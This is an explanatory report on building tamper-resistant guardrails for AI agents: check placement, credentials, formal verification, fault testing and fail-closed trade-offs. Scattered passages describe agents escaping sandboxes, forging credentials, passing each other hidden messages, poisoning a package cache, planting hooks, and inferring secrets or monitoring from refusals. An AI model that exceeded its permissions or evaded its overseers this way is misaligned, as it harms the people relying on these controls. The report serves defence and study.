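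Claude Code had a related flaw, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.2. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox made one settings file read-only but left its folder writable. If the project's main settings file did not exist when Claude Code started, code inside the sandbox could create it. The new file could define hooks, which many teams use for guardrails. The next time Claude Code started, those hooks would run outside the sandbox with the user's full authority. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), listed no known exploitation when it appeared in February.

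The sandbox's designers had evidently thought about tampering, since they protected the neighboring file. But their rule listed specific files to protect inside a writable folder, so it allowed writes by default to any file it didn't name or couldn't find. Making the whole settings folder read-only would also have protected files that didn't exist yet. A test also has to include a restart, because the planted hooks do nothing until then.

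### Four places to put the check

How hard a check is to alter depends mostly on whose authority protects it. The table is for an agent that can run shell commands under the developer's account.

| Where the check is | Who can alter it | What the agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Anyone whose text reaches the model | A persuasive passage in a file or web page |
| A hook or library in the harness | Any program under the developer's account | Write access to the harness's files or settings |
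| A separate process under another account | The machine's administrators | Administrator rights, or a flaw in the kernel or the check |
| A service on another machine | That machine's administrators and whoever deploys the service | A stolen administrator credential, or a flaw in the service |

A placement that makes the check hard to alter may still leave some routes uncovered. For example, a remote service can be very hard to alter and still never receive most of the agent's actions.

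An instruction in the prompt can't be tamperproof, even if it is stored on a read-only disk, because hostile text reaches the same model. A check in code computes its verdict as *f*(*action*, *policy*). Hostile text may change the action the agent requests, but it is not part of the policy. With a prompt rule, the model's behavior is *M*(*rule*, *hostile text*, *task*), and no known method guarantees that the rule outweighs the other inputs. Li and colleagues point to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which shows that a policy in the prompt gives no guarantee and enforces the policy outside the model.

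Moving a model judge to another machine protects its weights and instructions but not its input. Li and colleagues describe such a monitor as separate from the agent but still exposed to the data.

A library inside the harness is a reasonable choice if the agent has no tool that writes files or runs code. The shop's support agent has no such tool, so it has no obvious way to edit a Python object in the harness's memory. The same library gives little protection against a coding agent. *Agenra* acknowledges that its boundary inside the Python process relies on the agent not holding references to protected objects, and that it "does not isolate arbitrary Python code".

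Moving the check into its own process helps only if that process runs under a different account from the agent's. Operating systems normally let a program stop other programs of the same user and edit that user's files. With separate accounts, the kernel blocks both. Installing software can undo this separation because some packages run their own scripts with administrator rights during installation. An agent that can install such packages freely can use them to replace the check. The harness can prevent this by installing the software beforehand, or by giving the agent administrator rights only inside a disposable virtual machine and running the check outside it.

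When the decision point is a remote service, the enforcement point needs just as much protection. Suppose the shop's policy server runs on another machine, but the harness contains the code that requests a verdict and then makes the payment. A coding agent in that harness could delete the request without touching the server. The gate at the payment service avoids this because it both requests the verdict and holds the means to pay.

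### Who holds the credentials

If only the gate has the payment key, the payment service rejects any payment request that bypasses the gate. A forgotten route then causes an error instead of an unchecked refund. Network isolation has the same advantage but protects against different mistakes. If an engineer accidentally opens a connection to the payment service, the agent still can't make payments through it without the key.

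*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a monitor that can work this way for web requests:

1. The agent submits a request without the secret key.
2. The monitor compares the request with the policy, using the authenticated identity of whoever the agent acts for.
3. If the verdict is "allow", the monitor adds the key and the request goes to the service.
4. If the verdict is "deny", the request never leaves, and the agent receives an explanation.

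The monitor must add the key only to requests for the intended service, and it must keep the key out of the reply, since a server may send it back. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says one of the agents' techniques was to capture credentials that a server reflected back.

The same incident shows the danger of sharing a credential widely. Many test workloads shared one credential for an internal package server. Agents used it to leave one another messages, which required no exploit. In June, they exploited a flaw in the server to exchange it for an administrator's credential. OpenAI then removed the shared credential from new workloads. The agents also found 14 Hugging Face credentials with write access in a public dataset, so an agent may obtain credentials even if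 a company withholds its own.

Sometimes an agent does need a credential, for instance to delegate work to another agent. Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture*, use tokens whose holders can narrow their permissions but never widen them, modeled on a 2014 design called macaroons. These rely on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a message and that nobody can reverse in practice. In the basic construction, the gate keeps a secret key *k* and computes

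- *t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, "refund token 7")
- *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most 200 dollars")

and gives the agent the two texts with *t*₁. The agent can add a restriction for a helper by computing *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "order 1172 only"). The helper can't remove that restriction, because it would need *t*₁ and has only *t*₂. The gate can recompute the whole chain from *k* and then enforce every restriction in it. Anyone who steals the token can still use it within its limits, so it should also expire soon.

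Hegelich and colleagues state the general rule that intelligence may propose actions but "must never define its own authority". Storing credentials where the agent can't access them comes closest to enforcing that rule for services such as payments and email. It doesn't prevent actions that need no credential, such as deleting the developer's files.

### How ARM argues for all three requirements

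*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) presents the Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM), a proxy between the agent and its tool servers, and argues that it satisfies each of Anderson's requirements. ARM checks every call against four layers of rules: fixed limits such as protected paths, a check on where the data came from, limits derived from each tool's description, and the operator's own policy. Any layer can refuse the call.

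Chinaei argues that ARM meets the "always invoked" requirement because it is the only path to the tool server, so every call reaches its evaluation function. Chinaei also says that this depends on whoever deploys ARM routing all calls through it, which code alone can't guarantee. A coding agent's shell, for example, would bypass it.

The argument for calling ARM "tamperproof" is that it runs in a separate process from the model and the agent can't modify the rules, the record of data origins or the token listing its permissions. But ARM's threat model assumes that the attacker can't modify the enforcement layer, so tamper resistance is largely a premise of the design. Whether it holds depends on the deployment. The tools ARM may have to control include code execution, and code running under ARM's own account could stop the proxy or edit its files. The permission tokens are "frozen" Python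 objects, which prevents accidental changes but not deliberate ones by hostile code in the same process.

ARM's claim to be verifiable is the strongest of the three. It makes decisions without a language model, and people can test each layer separately. Chinaei reports about 910 lines of Python, although the sizes listed for the parts add up to about 1,260. Either way, ARM is far smaller than the operating system that Anderson's panel rejected, but it also depends on the Python interpreter and a graph library working correctly.

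### What refusals tell the agent

A refusal can also reveal information. In Chinaei's example, an agent follows instructions in hostile text and tries to read a protected system file, and ARM refuses. Unlike a "file not found" error, a refusal for lack of permission suggests that the file exists, and the agent can then email that fact to the attacker. Tracking only returned data gives no grounds for blocking the email, because the refused request returned none. Chinaei calls this pattern causality laundering.

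Repeated refusals reveal more. Suppose the shop's gate refuses refunds on accounts under a fraud investigation that the agent isn't supposed to know about. The agent can work out which of 20 accounts are under investigation by requesting a one-cent refund on each. Each allow-or-deny answer reveals at most one bit, so 20 answers reveal at most 20. If every refusal comes with one of eight reasons, each answer has nine possible values and can reveal up to log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits, or about 63 bits in all. An attacker can use the same method to map the policy and find what it doesn't cover. Chinaei cites an experiment by Jiralerspong, Kondrup and Bengio in which agents inferred from refusals alone that somebody was monitoring them.

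ARM defends against this by recording each refusal and linking it to the next tool call. It then refuses any call with such a link in its history. In a test with three hand-written attacks, one of which used this leak, ARM stopped all three and a deliberately simple baseline stopped none. This result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it would block legitimate calls.

The rule could block many legitimate calls, because the call after a refusal is often the agent's attempt to find a safer way. Anthropic and OpenAI both rely on such attempts to keep refusals from ending the task. Taken literally, ARM's published algorithm would also refuse every later call, because each refusal would trigger another. The rule can also miss an agent that waits, or that passes the information through several harmless-looking steps. Chinaei acknowledges both false alarms and missed chains.

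A simpler defense is to limit what a refusal reveals. The gate can safely tell the agent that 450 dollars exceeds the 200-dollar limit, since the agent supplied the amount and the limit is no secret. If the reason is based on protected data, such as the fraud investigation, the gate should record it only in the log and send the agent a neutral refusal. The gate can also give the same answer for a protected file and a missing one, and alert a person after several refusals. But an agent needs some explanation to correct an honest mistake, and Zheng and colleagues make such feedback a design requirement.

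### What everyone still has to trust

A well-placed check removes the agent and its model from the trusted computing base. *Kairos*, for example, assumes that the agent may be fully adversarial and try to mislead the monitor about the purpose of an action. Kairos must still trust the isolation layer, the monitor and the host machine, and assume that no channel bypasses them. *Agenra*'s list of trusted components extends to the compiler for its verified core and the Python code that passes calls to that core.

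If the check runs on the same machine as the agent, it depends on the kernel to keep their accounts separate. On July 19, agents in OpenAI's tests used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and take full control of the host machine. Running the agent in a virtual machine reduces the risk, because the agent then has to break the isolation layer as well as its own kernel, but that layer is also software with flaws.

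Administrators can change any check they run, and so can anyone with their credentials. In one OpenAI test run, agents used a signing key left behind by earlier agents to forge an administrator's credential for the package server. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents also gained administrator access to a research cluster that supported the company's virtual machines. OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards, but an agent with that access could have altered a guardrail running on the cluster.

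The channel that delivers updates to the check needs the same protection as the check itself. Earlier in July, the agents had planted their own software in the package server's cache under the name of a trusted image. A later request for that image could have fetched the agents' software instead, although OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload had fetched it. Closing the channel is not a solution, because known kernel flaws would then go unpatched.

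The update channel may be the easiest way to change the shop's gate. The shop's developer has a coding agent that works on several projects, including the gate's source code. If changes to that code go live automatically, the agent can raise the refund limit without touching the payment machine or stealing a key. A person has to approve each change to the gate from an account that the agent can't access.

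## Verifying the check with proofs, comparisons and injected faults

Whoever approves a change to the shop's gate has to judge whether the new code is correct, and reading the code is weak evidence that it is. Anderson's panel wanted a check small enough to analyze completely, but a small program can still be wrong. Builders can prove that the code follows its policy, send the same requests through different parts of the system and compare the answers, or break the components the check depends on and see what still runs.

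### What a monitor can enforce

Verification can't help with a policy that no monitor could enforce. Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) considers monitors that follow a single run of a program and stop it just before a forbidden step. Such a monitor can base its decision only on what has happened so far, not on what will happen next or what would have happened with other inputs. Schneider proved that it can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. Formally, a policy is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the policy.

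"The agent never pays more than 200 dollars without approval" is a safety property, because the monitor can step in just before the payment. There is no such moment for "every customer eventually gets a reply", so it is not a safety property. A reply could always still arrive, and stopping the agent would only prevent it.

A monitor also can't enforce "The agent's emails reveal nothing about the fraud investigation", but for a different reason. Whether an email reveals anything depends on what the agent would have written without the investigation, and the monitor observes only one run. Builders usually enforce a stricter safety property instead, as Tether does with its labels. For example, they might forbid any email after the agent has read the investigation file.

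Schneider's result is an upper limit on what a monitor can enforce, and a monitor can't enforce some safety properties either. For example, it can't enforce "the agent replies within an hour", because it can't stop time from passing.

Most agent guardrails refuse or hold a forbidden call and let the agent continue. Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker showed in *Edit Automata* (2005) that monitors with these powers can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. Suppose the shop requires a ledger entry for every refund, and the agent makes the refund first. This breaks the rule, but a later entry would repair it. A monitor that can hold actions keeps the refund back until the agent submits the entry, then releases both. Without the entry, the refund is not made. This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the refund, which is the difficulty Kairos has with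 stand-in replies.

### One rule and its proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also state theorems about their programs, and a small trusted part of Lean checks the proofs. The decision point in *Agenra* is a compiled Lean program with Python code around it. In the main example, an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report. A tool called Sanitize selects the public fields, and this rule requires the body of the email to come from it:

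```
origin report_body { via: Send  argument: body  producer: Sanitize }
```

To apply the rule, the monitor gives every tool result a handle and records which call produced the result. The agent writes an email by naming handles, so it can't pass off the private report as the sanitized version. If another tool produces identical text, that text has a different handle and fails the check. The rule's author can also list operations, such as copying, that preserve the origin.

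The theorem needs a definition of origin that doesn't depend on the monitor's code. A result *j* has the required origin in two cases:

- Sanitize produced *j*.
- A listed operation produced *j* from a single earlier result *i*, and *i* has the required origin.

The researchers proved that the monitor's test returns true exactly when *j* has the required origin, so it never accepts a body with the wrong origin or rejects one with the right origin. They also proved that the monitor never admits an email whose body fails the test.

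The theorem covers the record of calls, not the content of the email, so it guarantees that Sanitize produced the text but not that Sanitize removed the secrets. The rule also had a gap, because an agent could run Sanitize on text written by an attacker and send the result to Alice. The researchers closed it by adding a rule that the input to Sanitize must come from the tool that reads the report. The theorem was true before and after this change, because the gap was in the policy.

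Several other assumptions lie outside the proofs:

| What has to be right | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| The description of each tool | In one test, a tool performed more deletions than its description listed, and the monitor let an undeclared deletion through |
| The label on each source | A private file with the label "Public" passes every rule about public data |
| The Python code | It could translate the policy incorrectly, or call a tool with different arguments from those that Lean checked |
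| The Lean compiler | The running program could behave differently from the source code in the proofs |
| The order of calls | The theorems assume one call at a time, so they don't cover overlapping calls |
| The policy | The monitor can't enforce a requirement that nobody wrote down |

### Checking a change to the policy

An edit can make a correct policy wrong. *Agenra* shows that even a more generous policy can break a legitimate task. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once. The monitor stores these as two permissions in that order, and each call uses up the first one that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A first, it uses the widened permission and can no longer delete B. The new policy also lets the agent delete A twice. A reviewer who compared the policies one request at a time would miss the broken task,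 because the new policy still allows each deletion when it is considered alone.

To approve a revision, Lean checks a relation between the old policy's usage counters and the new policy's. Whenever the old policy has a permission left for a call, the new policy must have one too, and the relation must still hold after both policies count the call. By induction, call sequences of any length that worked under the old policy will still work under the new one. The researchers wrote 51 revisions to test the checks, which approved all 21 that preserved the required workflows and none of the 30 that broke one.

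A revision can pass this check and still be unsafe. Allowing two emails instead of one preserves every old workflow but lets the agent send the report twice. Raising the shop's refund limit to 500 dollars would also break no existing task.

A program looks for forbidden sequences by searching every sequence of calls up to a chosen length. For the email example, with six tools, it visited 66,575 states in less than a second at a length of six events. At eight events it visited 12.3 million states, about 185 times as many, and took 154 seconds. The method therefore suits short workflows such as a refund but not a day of programming.

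### Missing data in a verified policy

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guardrail whose policies are themselves Lean programs. A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the guardrail, LeanGuard, allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- At least one permit applies.
- Every requirement that applies is met.
- No prohibition applies.
- No rule ended in an error.

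The condition about errors prevents the fault in the XACML example, where a refund request without an amount matched no rule denying it. LeanGuard would treat the missing amount as an error and refuse the request.

Rules can also require that something happened earlier, that it happened in the preceding event, or that a condition has held ever since it happened. For example, one rule for a retail agent requires the customer to have confirmed the exact exchange, and each confirmation works only once.

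Proving a program correct requires a specification separate from the program, so Sankar and colleagues defined the meaning of a policy a second time in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. They proved that the program and the logical definition agree for every possible history of events. Their proof covers the code that runs, whereas SoundGate's proofs cover a simplified model of its program.

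The researchers tested LeanGuard on 278 customer-service tasks with five language models. Without it, the agents made at least 33 calls that broke the Lean policy and changed data, in 28 of 1,390 runs, and with it they made none. Sankar and colleagues point out that this result follows from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls its own policy allows.

LeanGuard's policies, which a language model drafted and people corrected by hand, cover only part of the benchmark's written rules. Another model compared the guarded runs with the full written rules and flagged 88 of the 1,349 runs in which the agent also received feedback on refusals. The theorem held in all 88. Some of the flags were the second model's own mistakes, because it lacked some of the facts that LeanGuard had. Others involved requirements missing from the Lean policy, such as a limit on the total extra mobile data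 an agent may grant. In a few runs, the software that recorded the customer's consent had produced an incorrect confirmation, such as one that left out the customer's limit on a payment.

Another test shows the limit of checking only tool calls. On a benchmark of deliberate attacks, 289 attacks succeeded despite LeanGuard, even though it allowed no call that changed data in any of them and no calls at all in 158. The harm was in what the agent wrote to the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis.

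A policy written in a proof language also allows a search for permitted alternatives to a refused call. Sankar and colleagues ran such a search on 252 recorded refusals caused by a bad argument. In 88 of them, Lean found a change and proved it acceptable. In 64 of those 88, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received these suggestions, because the search ran after the tests. If an agent did use one, the guardrail would still have to check the new call, since the facts might have changed.

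### Security relative to a reference agent

A proof that a monitor follows its policy does not show that the policy stops prompt injection. Showing that requires a definition of what an injection adds. Noninterference, a classical property under which nothing an attacker observes may depend on the user's private data, is too strict to serve as that definition. For example, an assistant that answers meeting requests has to reveal when its user is free. Someone could list the permitted disclosures, but every task would need a new list.

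*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines an agent's security relative to its task, by comparing the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. An agent leaks data if two runs with the same untrusted content but different private data look different to the attacker. It is relatively secure if the reference agent can also leak every such difference, perhaps when given different untrusted content, such as another email.

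Suppose an attacker's email tells the meeting assistant to send its user's calendar, and the assistant obeys. The attacker could have learned the same thing by asking for a meeting, so the injection leaks nothing new. But if the assistant obeys an email telling it to send a password reset code, it is insecure, because no email would make the reference agent send the code.

This definition compares several runs, so a monitor can't check it while the agent works. It has to be proved beforehand for a particular kind of agent and monitor. Dongol did this for a range of designs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The main result is that, whatever text the model mistakes for an instruction, every plan is relatively secure under a monitor that permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent reads anything untrusted. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a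 single call, that when the model obeys does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their exact timing.

The agent must lose the tools before it reads the untrusted text. If it reads an email, then loses its sending tool, and only then opens a secret file, the file is safe. But if private data was already in the agent's memory, an injected call can send it after the agent reads the email and before it loses the tool.

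Dongol also uses a proof to show why an approval should cover the exact content of a call. If a user's approval lets the agent make its next "send" call with any text, an injected call can use the approval to send private data. If the approval covers only a particular reply, the injected call can send only that reply. An attacker who can time messages can still learn a little, because the reply goes out a step early if the private data is identical to it.

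These definitions are about leaks. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* applies the same comparison to what an agent does. A user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the agent obeys whatever the invoice contains:

| Instruction hidden in the invoice | What the agent does | Could the reference agent do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pays Bob | Yes |
| Change the payee to Mallory | Pays Mallory | Yes, if the invoice named Mallory as the payee |
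| Also pay Mallory £1,000 | Makes two payments | No, it makes only one |
| Delete Bob's email afterwards | Pays Bob and deletes the email | No, it never deletes anything in this task |

The payment to Mallory passes the test, although no user would want it. The plan pays whichever payee the invoice names, so a forged invoice with no hidden instruction would have the same effect. The fix should go in the plan, for example as a step that compares the payee with a list of known suppliers.

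An agent can also pass separate tests for leaks and actions yet still be vulnerable, because each test may use a different run of the reference agent. Suppose the reference agent sometimes reveals a secret and sometimes makes a payment, but never does both in one run. An injected agent that always does both would pass each test. Dongol defines a stricter property, relative robustness, which requires the same reference runs to match both the leak and the actions. In one of Dongol's models, a support desk passes the separate tests but fails the combined one when an injection makes its language model accept any customer's identity.

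These results have two practical limits. A monitor that refuses everything counts as relatively secure, because the reference agent under the same monitor can't do anything either. Builders therefore have to measure completed tasks as well. The comparison also needs a fixed plan, so it doesn't apply to a coding agent that chooses each call as it goes.

### The same request at four interception points

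Proofs about a decision point don't cover the code that sends it requests. An operator who writes one policy expects it to have the same effect wherever the system intercepts a call. Shaw tested whether this holds in Oathpost by using differential testing, which gives the same input to components that should agree and compares their outputs. Shaw built both Oathpost and the tests and ran all the experiments on one laptop, so the results show what the method can find, not how guardrails perform in general.

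The comparison used 1,540 cases that the decision point could evaluate. Shaw sent each one through Oathpost's library inside the agent's process and, where possible, through the other three interception points:

| Interception point | Same result as the library | Different result | No decision | Could not carry the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of tool servers | 345 | 0 | 0 | 1,195 |
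| Network proxy | 1,173 | 0 | 0 | 367 |
| Hook for coding agents | 347 | 0 | 5 | 1,188 |

In each run, the decision, reasons and audit record matched in all 1,865 comparisons. The only defect was that the hook did not request a verdict when an argument contained a very large integer, which accounts for the five cases without a decision.

The last column shows that the hook, as tested, could not convey the information needed for 1,188 of the cases (77%). In 857 of these, the cause was that Shaw's test program never used the coding agent's own file and web tools, which would have supplied a path or an address. The other 331 were due to limits of the hook itself, which can't report, for example, when a user's credential expires.

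A rule can lose its effect when the interception point omits data the rule needs. Suppose the shop permits connections only to its payment service, but its gateway sends requests to the decision point without a destination. Oathpost then marks the rule "not applicable" and allows the call. The restriction is still in the policy file, and every interception point that omits the destination gets the same result, so comparing results reveals no fault. The operator has to test each rule at every point where it should apply.

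Comparing only the final decisions can also miss faults. Shaw deliberately made the interception points drop the arguments of calls before requesting a decision. In 97 of 217 cases, the decision stayed the same because no rule depended on the missing arguments. The test suite caught these cases only because it compared the request that reached the decision point with the original call. Otherwise, the fault would have stayed hidden until somebody added a rule that depended on an argument.

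### Small faults in two policy engines

To find out how well Oathpost's two policy engines expose each other's faults, Shaw made 350 altered copies of the engines and the code they share. Each copy, called a mutant, contained one small change, such as "equal" replaced by "not equal" or a missing "not". Seven gave no result, mostly because they would not load. Shaw ran the other 343 on the test cases:

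| What the tests revealed | Mutants |
|---|---|
| The two engines disagreed on at least one case | 228 (66%) |
| An engine crashed, or the policy no longer compiled | 17 (5%) |
| Only a stricter comparison or a person's written answer exposed the fault | 12 (3%) |
| Nothing noticed the change | 86 (25%) |

Some of the 86 surviving mutants don't change the program's behavior, so 25% is an upper limit on the faults that the tests missed. Seventeen of the mutants in the 66% made the engines disagree on only one case, so in practice such a fault could go unnoticed for a long time before a request triggered it.

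When the engines disagree, there is no verdict, so Oathpost's fail-open default can let the call go ahead even though the disagreement has revealed a fault in the policy code.

Oathpost's two engines are also less independent than they appear, because both receive network addresses, file paths and text patterns that the same helper code has already processed. A fault in that code gives both engines the same wrong input, and they agree on the wrong answer. Of the 108 mutants in the helpers, 38 survived every test, and Shaw caught another five only because a person had written down the correct answer beforehand. Oathpost's comparison also ignores changes that an engine makes to a call's arguments, so it would miss a case where one engine removes a secret key from a request and the other leaves it in.

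### Whether the record is complete

An audit record helps an investigator only if it contains every decision. Many systems protect their records with a hash chain, in which each entry's hash also covers the hash of the entry before it:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ followed by entry *i*)

If somebody changes an old entry, its hash no longer matches, and the chain check fails. But if a crash erases the newest entries, the remaining chain is shorter and still valid. The shop could pay a 450-dollar refund, lose the record of who approved it, and find nothing wrong with the log.

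In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) tested whether Oathpost can lose records in this way. Oathpost's decision point saves every decision before it replies, and it returns an error if it can't save one. Shaw injected 13 types of fault into the decision point and the services it needs, including crashes, freezes, network failures, delays and full storage. Shaw tested each type five times and did five runs without a fault, for a total of 70 runs. Because a valid chain can be incomplete, Shaw kept a separate list of what each client had received and compared it with the chain.

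The clients sent 155,946 requests. They received 125,112 decisions and 29,166 refusals caused by errors, and the other 1,668 requests got no reply. Every decision that reached a client appeared exactly once in the record, and the record contained only decisions that clients had requested.

A test that finds no losses might be unable to detect them. Shaw therefore repeated the database crash with a weaker setting, which lets the database confirm a save before the entry is safely on disk. Across five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared, at least one in each run. The comparison with the clients' list revealed these losses, although every hash chain still passed verification.

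The result is weaker than the large number of requests suggests. Most requests arrived when nothing was changing, while losses happen in the fraction of a second around a crash. For most types of fault, the meaningful sample is therefore five faults. If those five were independent, seeing no losses would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to a 45% chance that such a fault loses something, since 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05. Shaw also injected only one fault at a time and did not test a power failure.

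Even a complete record of decisions doesn't show which actions were carried out. The database contained 287 decisions whose clients never received a reply. Another 4,548 decisions reached the client more than two seconds after it sent the request, by which time Oathpost's client library would have timed out. An auditor who finds "allow" in the record therefore also needs the payment service's records to confirm that the refund happened.

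Shaw made 17,810 calls through the client library to a tool function that wrote to a log each time it ran. Some runs had no fault, and in the others Shaw killed the database, the decision point or the cache. When the operator had chosen to enforce the policy and fail closed, no call ran without a recorded "allow".

When the cache that held the counts of earlier calls failed, the decision point treated those counts as zero for users with less strict settings. It still returned an ordinary decision and noted in the record that it had not evaluated some of the rules. A limit on the number of refunds would have had no effect during such a fault, even though every request received a verdict.

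### An ordered test of the failure path

Shaw's 13 faults do not include garbled replies, or overload as a separate fault. The 70 runs also did not test whether a call that the policy denies stays denied during a fault, because the users whose calls had to fail closed sent only permitted calls. A team can test these cases as well by following the steps below on a test copy of its own system.

1. **List the dependencies.** Include the policy file, the policy server, the database, the cache, any model that judges actions, the network between them and the program that runs the check.
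2. **Replace the real tool with a harmless stand-in.** It should write to its own log whenever it runs, so that the test doesn't rely on the guardrail's log.
3. **Test the system without a fault.** A permitted call should run, and a forbidden call should not. Use the permitted call as the main probe in the later steps. If the guardrail refuses it during a fault, the fault must be the reason, whereas a forbidden call might fail because the policy is still working.
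4. **Show that the test can detect a failure.** Set the guardrail to fail open, stop the policy server and send the permitted call. The stand-in should run. If it doesn't, something else is blocking the call, and the later results will mean nothing. Then set the guardrail to fail closed again.
5. **Kill each dependency in turn.** Do it once before the call and once while the check is waiting for a reply. Also start the system with the checking program missing.
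6. **Freeze each dependency.** A frozen process keeps its connections open but never answers. In Shaw's tests, the database could not apply its own time limits while it was frozen, so the enforcement point needs a time limit of its own.
7. **Delay each reply until after the time limit.** Let the late reply arrive. A late "allow" must not start a call that the harness has already refused. Repeat the test with a forbidden call, whose denial also arrives late.
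8. **Corrupt each reply.** Try an empty reply, one that stops halfway, one with an unknown verdict, and a denial with other text around it. Remove a piece of data that a rule needs, and check that the rule reports an error instead of finding no match.
9. **Overload each dependency.** Send more requests than it can handle, and then send the permitted call. Oathpost's decision point accepts 64 requests at once and immediately turns away the next one, which has the same effect on the client as an outage.
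10. **Confirm that nothing ran.** After each fault, restore the dependency and wait until every time limit and retry has passed, because a waiting call may start only when the system recovers. Then read the stand-in's log. It should contain no call without a valid "allow" that arrived in time.

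## What failing closed costs and when failing open is defensible

A guardrail that fails closed also refuses harmless calls whenever it can't check them. If the shop's policy server is down for an hour, customers with broken cameras wait an hour for their refunds. Builders who fail open usually want to avoid such disruptions. But many of the problems people blame on failing closed come from a strict policy, or from having a check at all.

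### Legitimate work refused

Sankar and colleagues ran LeanGuard with an especially strict setting on DTap, a benchmark of harmless tasks and attacks. The agents could read public data and the customer's own records, but they had no permission to change anything and no way to get it. Their success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

Very little of that loss came from failing closed. Outside the medical tasks, 61.7% of the calls that LeanGuard stopped in harmless runs lacked authority or approval, and the read-only setting was meant to stop them. Agents solved 1,918 harmless cases only without the guardrail, and a fail-closed check was the first thing to go wrong in just 103 of them (5.4%). About half of those 103 were medical cases in which LeanGuard blocked the patient's registration, and most later calls failed because the patient did not exist.

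The loss also depended on the kind of task. Harmless telecom tasks rarely need changes, and their success rate stayed at about 75% while the share of direct attacks that succeeded fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. On the separate customer-service benchmark, where the policy allowed changes that the customer had confirmed, the task success rate fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when LeanGuard refused without explanation. When it explained its refusals, the rate was 70.9%, a drop from 72.7% small enough to be due to chance.

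A check can also refuse legitimate work because it lacks information. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026) present IntentFlow in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. IntentFlow compares the recipient, file or address in a call with what the user asked for. For comparison, they built a simplified check in the style of CaMeL, an earlier defense against prompt injection. Both checks blocked all 50 attacks in a test where the agent used a trusted but wrong value, such as the legal team's address instead of the manager's. The simplified check also rejected 16 of 50 harmless tasks, because it required each value to appear word for word in the request and those users had referred to a person or a server by another name. IntentFlow looked such names up in a hand-made directory and rejected none of the harmless tasks.

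### Delay and capacity

Shaw reports that the median decision in Oathpost took 39.5 milliseconds inside the agent's process, 43.9 in the hook, 54.7 in the network proxy and 91.8 in the gateway. An agent that makes 200 calls one after another would wait about 8 to 18 seconds in total. A remote scanner is slower, at about 600 milliseconds per scan according to *Design Decisions*, the documentation of hooks that send a coding tool's prompts and responses to the scanning service AIRS. A guardrail that fails open causes the same delays if it waits for the verdict.

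Capacity matters more to the choice of default, because an overloaded check returns no verdict. In Shaw's tests on a laptop, Oathpost could give one customer a median of 58.5 decisions per second while returning 99% of answers within half a second. That rate ranged from 19.4 to 63.9 between repetitions, and a production server may do better. The rate is limited because Oathpost saves each decision before it answers and must add one customer's decisions to a single chain in order.

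That rate is enough for one support agent, but not for a hundred coding agents that each make a call every second. A slow database lowers it further. When Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database, Oathpost delivered about one decision per second while clients requested 30. A team whose guardrail fails closed could therefore lose nearly all its agents' work even if no component crashes.

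### Outages

Shaw also compared the two failure settings during the same faults. In each 60-second run, Shaw killed a component for 20 seconds, with one role set to fail closed and another set to fail open.

| Component killed | Calls refused (role that fails closed) | Calls that ran without a decision in time (role that fails open) |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 199 of 2,183 (9%) | 62 of 1,888 (3%) |
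| Decision point | 60 of 1,857 (3%) | 41 of 1,770 (2%) |
| Cache | 105 of 2,123 (5%) | 65 of 1,989 (3%) |

The fault lasted a third of each run, but the shares are much lower, probably because callers waited for each reply and so made fewer calls during the fault. In Shaw's other fault tests, service usually returned within a second of the repair and always within five seconds, so the length of a real outage would depend mostly on how quickly somebody notices and fixes the fault.

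Failing closed can block an agent even when the guardrail's own code works. *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a report on Cursor's forum, describes an editor fault that stopped hooks from starting. Because the user had set the hook to fail closed, the agent could not run shell commands, sometimes for minutes. Tightening a default can also break working setups. In *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed*, another user complains that an update made Cursor block actions when a hook returned an empty value, which earlier versions had treated as permission.

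### Refusals provoked on purpose

Some websites lock an account after several wrong passwords, which lets anyone who knows the username lock the owner out. Agent guardrails can have the same weakness. According to Anthropic, when nobody is available to answer, Claude Code ends a run after three refusals in a row or 20 in total. A hostile file could therefore stop an overnight job by causing the agent to attempt three forbidden actions in a row.

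An attacker who steers one agent could also have it flood a shared decision point with harmless calls. If the guardrail fails closed, the shop's other agents stop too. If it fails open, the attacker can send a harmful call unchecked during the flood. The better defense is to limit each agent's calls before they reach the decision point, so that one agent can't use up the capacity the others need.

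### People who stop reading

A guardrail could often ask a person instead of refusing, but people approve most of what agents ask. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and its August 2026 figure was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 of 100 requests if only three were bad. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, though.

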